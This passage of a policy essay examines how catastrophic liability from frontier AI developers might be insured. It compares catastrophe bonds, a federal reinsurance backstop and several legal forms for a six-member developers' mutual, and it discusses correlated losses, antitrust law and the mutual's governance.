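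The main advantage for victims is that a $2 billion bond puts $2 billion in a trust before any accident, while a retrospective premium of the same size is only a competitor's promise to pay afterward. Investors worldwide also have far more money than insurers. They would demand more interest from a developer they considered careless, which is presumably how the bonds would raise safety standards.

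If investors wanted the 6 to 10 percent of the limit that insurers mentioned to Trout, a $2 billion bond would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, and a $10 billion bond up to $1 billion. Trout and colleagues report that such bonds supply only about 0.5 percent of the cover even in cyber insurance. They add that investors know much less than developers about the dangers of a new model, so someone would still have to inspect the developer before investors could set a sensible price. Weil is one of the report's 37 authors, though he may not share this doubt.

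A bond also needs a trigger, the event that makes investors pay. If the trigger is the amount courts award, investors may have to leave their money in the trust for ten years while lawsuits continue. A simpler trigger, such as a public estimate that damage from one model has passed $5 billion, would settle payment sooner, but the bond would pay nothing for an accident that cost $4.9 billion. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* identifies this gap between the trigger and the real loss as a weakness and notes that nobody has developed a suitable measure for AI.

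Investors like hurricane bonds partly because a hurricane has little effect on the rest of their investments. An AI catastrophe might have a larger effect. Trout and colleagues estimate that the leading AI-related companies have produced about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT launched in 2022. A pension fund that held both an index of American shares and an AI catastrophe bond could lose money on both at once, and would want extra interest for that risk.

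### A federal backstop

A government can pay for losses that no private pool could survive. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes three layers: compulsory private insurance, an industry pool for recurring losses, and federal reinsurance for rare, extreme ones. Trout's mutual, unlike Stetler's pool, would cover catastrophes and leave ordinary accidents to commercial insurers. Trout's division makes better use of the developers' money, since commercial insurers already sell some cover for ordinary claims.

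In the six-member example, a federal layer would have to pay up to $87 billion after a $100 billion loss. Trout and colleagues argue that the government is already exposed to such a loss, because it would be under great pressure to help the victims or rescue the economy. By committing in advance, it could set conditions in return, such as security requirements or a yearly fee. It could also give the mutual insurer summary scores from classified tests of whether a model helps people build weapons, which no private inspector could produce.

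The right fee depends on the probability of a catastrophic accident, which nobody knows. If a $100 billion accident happened once in a thousand years across the industry, the federal layer would cost $87 million a year on average, or $14.5 million for each developer. If it happened once in a hundred years, each developer should pay $145 million a year. A Congress that wanted to help the industry could choose the lower fee and justify it as cautious. Trout and colleagues say the nuclear system has earned the government modest net revenue, but they call the terrorism programme a straight subsidy that may have made policyholders less careful.

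Congress could also reduce the federal layer in stages. It did this for reactors, where a federal indemnity shrank and then disappeared as the operators' retrospective premiums grew. For an AI pool, the government might at first cover losses above $5 billion and raise that threshold by $1 billion a year until the pool covered the first $13 billion. This would give the developers time to build up the fund, but also eight years to lobby against each increase.

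Some industry officials have called for a federal backstop, according to the Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* judges that a backstop has the most capacity of the six arrangements but the worst near-term political prospects, because no large accident has forced the government to act. If that is right, the government will most likely create a backstop only after the kind of disaster it is meant to cover.

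### Choosing a legal form

The proposals for a mutual include little about who would license it. Trout and colleagues call it a group captive, a term that leaves its domicile open. The table compares four ways to set up the six-member pool.

| | Risk retention group | Admitted mutual | Offshore group captive with fronting | Federally created pool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervisor | The state that licenses it, with limited powers for the others | Its domicile and every state where it sells | The offshore regulator for the captive, and American states for the fronting insurer | Whichever agency Congress chooses |
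| Permitted cover | Liability only | Liability and property, with state review of policy wording | Whatever the fronting insurer's policy may cover | Whatever Congress allows |
| Guaranty fund | None | Yes, within low limits | Only for the fronting insurer's policy, within low limits | None, unless Congress creates one |
| Acceptance by states that mandate insurance | Doubtful, and dependent on the federal court circuit | Yes | Yes, because an admitted insurer issues the policy | Yes, if Congress requires it |
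| Victims' direct claims | States other than the domicile may be unable to require them | Where state law allows them | Against the fronting insurer where state law allows, but not normally against the captive | Yes, if Congress grants them |

An admitted mutual looks best for victims, but state rules would probably prevent it from offering enough coverage. Many states bar an insurer from exposing more than 10 percent of its surplus to a single risk. With a surplus of $3 billion, the mutual could retain only $300 million of each member's policy, though it was designed to pay $13 billion. To retain more, it would have to persuade regulators to count members' retrospective premiums as surplus or to grant an exemption.

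Fronting does not work at this scale because the fronting insurer would want collateral for the $10 billion the fund lacked, and the developers would have to deposit that money or find banks to guarantee it.

A risk retention group avoids both problems, because its domicile has discretion over capital and federal law lets it operate without a fronting insurer. It is probably the quickest way to start a voluntary pool in the United States. Its weaknesses affect victims, but the members could give victims a direct claim under the policy. This would cost the members nothing unless they hoped to avoid paying after a bankruptcy. A state with an insurance mandate should be suspicious of a pool that refused to include such a claim.

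Only Congress could solve every problem in the table or compel developers across the country to join. But it could also set poor terms and leave them in place for decades. It might be sensible to form a risk retention group first and have Congress adopt its rules if the group showed that it could inspect its members. Some developers would have to go first voluntarily, and based on the arithmetic above, they have little reason to.

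### A pool with six members

Six companies are too few for their losses to average out, so the pool cannot base premiums on past losses as a shipowners' club does. The pool also depends on every member staying. If one developer left and withdrew its $500 million, the most the pool could pay would fall from $13 billion to $10.5 billion, and each of the others would owe more after an accident.

Trout and colleagues reply that having few customers helps prevent accidents. A mutual with six members can know each of them very well, and preventing losses is the cheapest way to reduce the capital it needs. This is a good reason to form an inspection body backed by capital, but it does not add to the money available for claims. The pool could recruit smaller developers and cloud companies, but a company that could pay only a $100 million retrospective premium would add a new source of $10 billion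 accidents and very little cover.

### Losses with a shared cause

If the same flaw led to $10 billion accidents at three developers and bankrupted all three, the pool would owe $30 billion. It would have the $3 billion fund and $2 billion in retrospective premiums from each of the three survivors, so victims would receive 30 cents on the dollar. If all six developers had such accidents and failed, none would be left to pay the premiums, and victims would receive 5 cents on the dollar from the fund.

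Shared research would reduce this danger, because a safety method that every member adopted would prevent many accidents. It would also increase the danger, because an attacker who found a way around that method could get around it at all six companies. The mutual could require each member to keep a second safeguard that it had developed separately, though this would duplicate some work.

Trout's case studies suggest that insurers cope fairly well with dangers they have thought of, even when they can't estimate them precisely. Insurers had hardly considered terrorism before September 2001 or long business closures before COVID-19, so the losses were ruinous. Trout therefore wants the law to make the insurer search for new threats systematically. This might help it set aside more money or write a limit for shared events into its policies, but the pool would still need the government to cover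 the missing $21 billion in the example.

### Competitors as inspectors

An engineer who checks how well a competitor protects its models might learn how the competitor builds them. Members could also vote for rules that delay a rival's product. If five developers required the sixth to test a new model for another three months, an outsider would find it hard to tell whether the delay prevented an accident or just gave the five time to sell their own models.

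Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* argues that each AI company's fate already depends on the others' conduct, as nuclear operators' did after Three Mile Island, so self-preservation should make them cooperate. The comparison leaves out that, unlike AI companies, most American electricity companies in 1979 served separate territories and did not compete for customers, so an inspector from another utility had little to steal.

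Friedman's law firms are a better example, because they compete fiercely for clients and still insure one another. But an inspector can review how a law firm checks for conflicts of interest without learning anything that would help a rival win its clients, whereas an inspector judging the safety of a frontier model may need to see how the company trained it.

The mutual could employ its own inspectors and bar them from working for any member for several years. It could also rely on outside auditors. On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord under which each developer should have an independent auditor test its safety controls. They also agreed to meet regularly on standards, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. The accord has no penalties and does not say what the auditors must test. A mutual could put the same commitments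 in its policies and end the cover of any member that stopped its audits. If the law required cover, losing it would be a severe penalty, and competitors could impose it without seeing one another's secrets.

### Competition law

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and the mutual's members would be competitors. Friedman thinks genuine cooperation on safety would be legal under the courts' "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits, but suggests that a statute could include an exemption to remove doubt. Afroze would also give the sector pools some antitrust immunity.

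Whether the mutual's rules would be exempt from federal antitrust law probably depends on what its members agree to. The McCarran-Ferguson Act exempts much of the business of insurance where states regulate it, and setting premiums from pooled loss records is close to the core of that business. An agreement not to train models above a certain size, or to release them only on certain dates, restricts what the companies sell and might not count as insurance. Unfortunately, these rules might matter most for preventing a catastrophe.

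Membership is another problem because, under a mandate, the members could shut down a competitor by rejecting its application. A narrow exemption could protect safety rules that a government agency had reviewed, and let a rejected developer appeal to that agency. The agency would need enough expertise to recognise a safety rule that was really aimed at a competitor, and a government with that expertise could arguably write the rules itself.

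### Developers rich enough to stay out

Google and Microsoft could pay a $10 billion claim without insurance. Joining the pool would make them pay for weaker companies' accidents, and the safest of the rich developers would have the strongest reason to refuse. Suppose one developer has a 0.2 percent chance each year of causing a $10 billion loss and each of the other five has a 1 percent chance. The safer developer would lose an average of $20 million a year on its own, but about $87 million a year in the pool if all six stayed solvent and shared losses equally.

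The mutual could charge the safest developer less, but it would first have to know that this developer was five times safer than the others. It could not learn this from claims for centuries. Inspectors might form an opinion, but the five companies that would have to pay more would probably dispute it.

Trout proposes making the cover compulsory and barring pure captives. If the developers then failed to form a mutual, policymakers would threaten to create a joint underwriting association, in which regulators compel insurance companies to sell the cover together. Trout expects an association to charge much more than a mutual, so the threat should encourage the developers to cooperate. The threat may not be credible if it comes from one state, since insurers could stop doing business there. If neither a mutual nor an association formed, the mandate would amount to a ban on training, which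 Trout calls a pyrrhic victory.

A law could let a rich developer stay out of the mutual if it put the full $13 billion in trust and an independent insurer kept a share of the risk, as suggested earlier for pure captives. Few companies would accept, because at a 10 percent cost of capital the trust would cost $1.3 billion a year, before counting any income it earned.

### Owners who write their own rules

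A mutual's members choose its board, and all of them would like to pay less. If the six cut their advance payments from $500 million to $100 million each, they would save money every year, but victims would learn of the change only after an accident. The most the pool could pay would fall only from $13 billion to $10.6 billion, which might look acceptable to a regulator who checked only the policy limits. But the cash in the fund would fall from $3 billion to $600 million, and about 94 percent of the cover would depend on retrospective premiums.

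AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that insurers judge risk more honestly than verifiers paid by developers, because insurers lose money when they are wrong. Car insurers fund crash-test ratings and want them to be accurate. A mutual also has money at stake, but its owners are the companies being inspected. If all six founders believed a catastrophe was nearly impossible, their mutual would probably assess the risk the same way. An outside insurer or reinsurer with its own money in the pool could challenge that assessment.

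Trout would accept only an insurer with a high rating from an agency such as AM Best, which would make it harder for members to undercapitalize the mutual. A law could also require that most directors have no ties to any member and that some board seats go to people an accident might harm. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body that would test frontier models for up to 30 days before release, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Its board would consist of technical experts, most of them independent, and developers would fund the body under government oversight. A mutual could make such a body's approval a condition of cover, so that its owners would supply the money without writing the safety rules.

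Liability law could also tempt a mutual to set low standards. In negligence cases, courts often compare the defendant's conduct with industry practice, which a mutual that insured every leading developer would strongly influence. If the mutual recommended a demanding new test, any member that skipped it would be easier to sue, and the mutual would pay the damages. Trout suggests solving this problem with strict liability. The mutual would then pay whether or not the member had followed industry practice, so it could save money only by preventing accidents.

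The members might also use the mutual to lobby for limits on their liability. Trout cites a study that found surprisingly little evidence that insurers influenced the main changes to American injury law in the 1970s and 1980s. But those insurers were lobbying on behalf of customers, whereas a developers' mutual would be lobbying for its owners, some of the world's richest companies. Any limits it won would reduce the compensation it was founded to pay.
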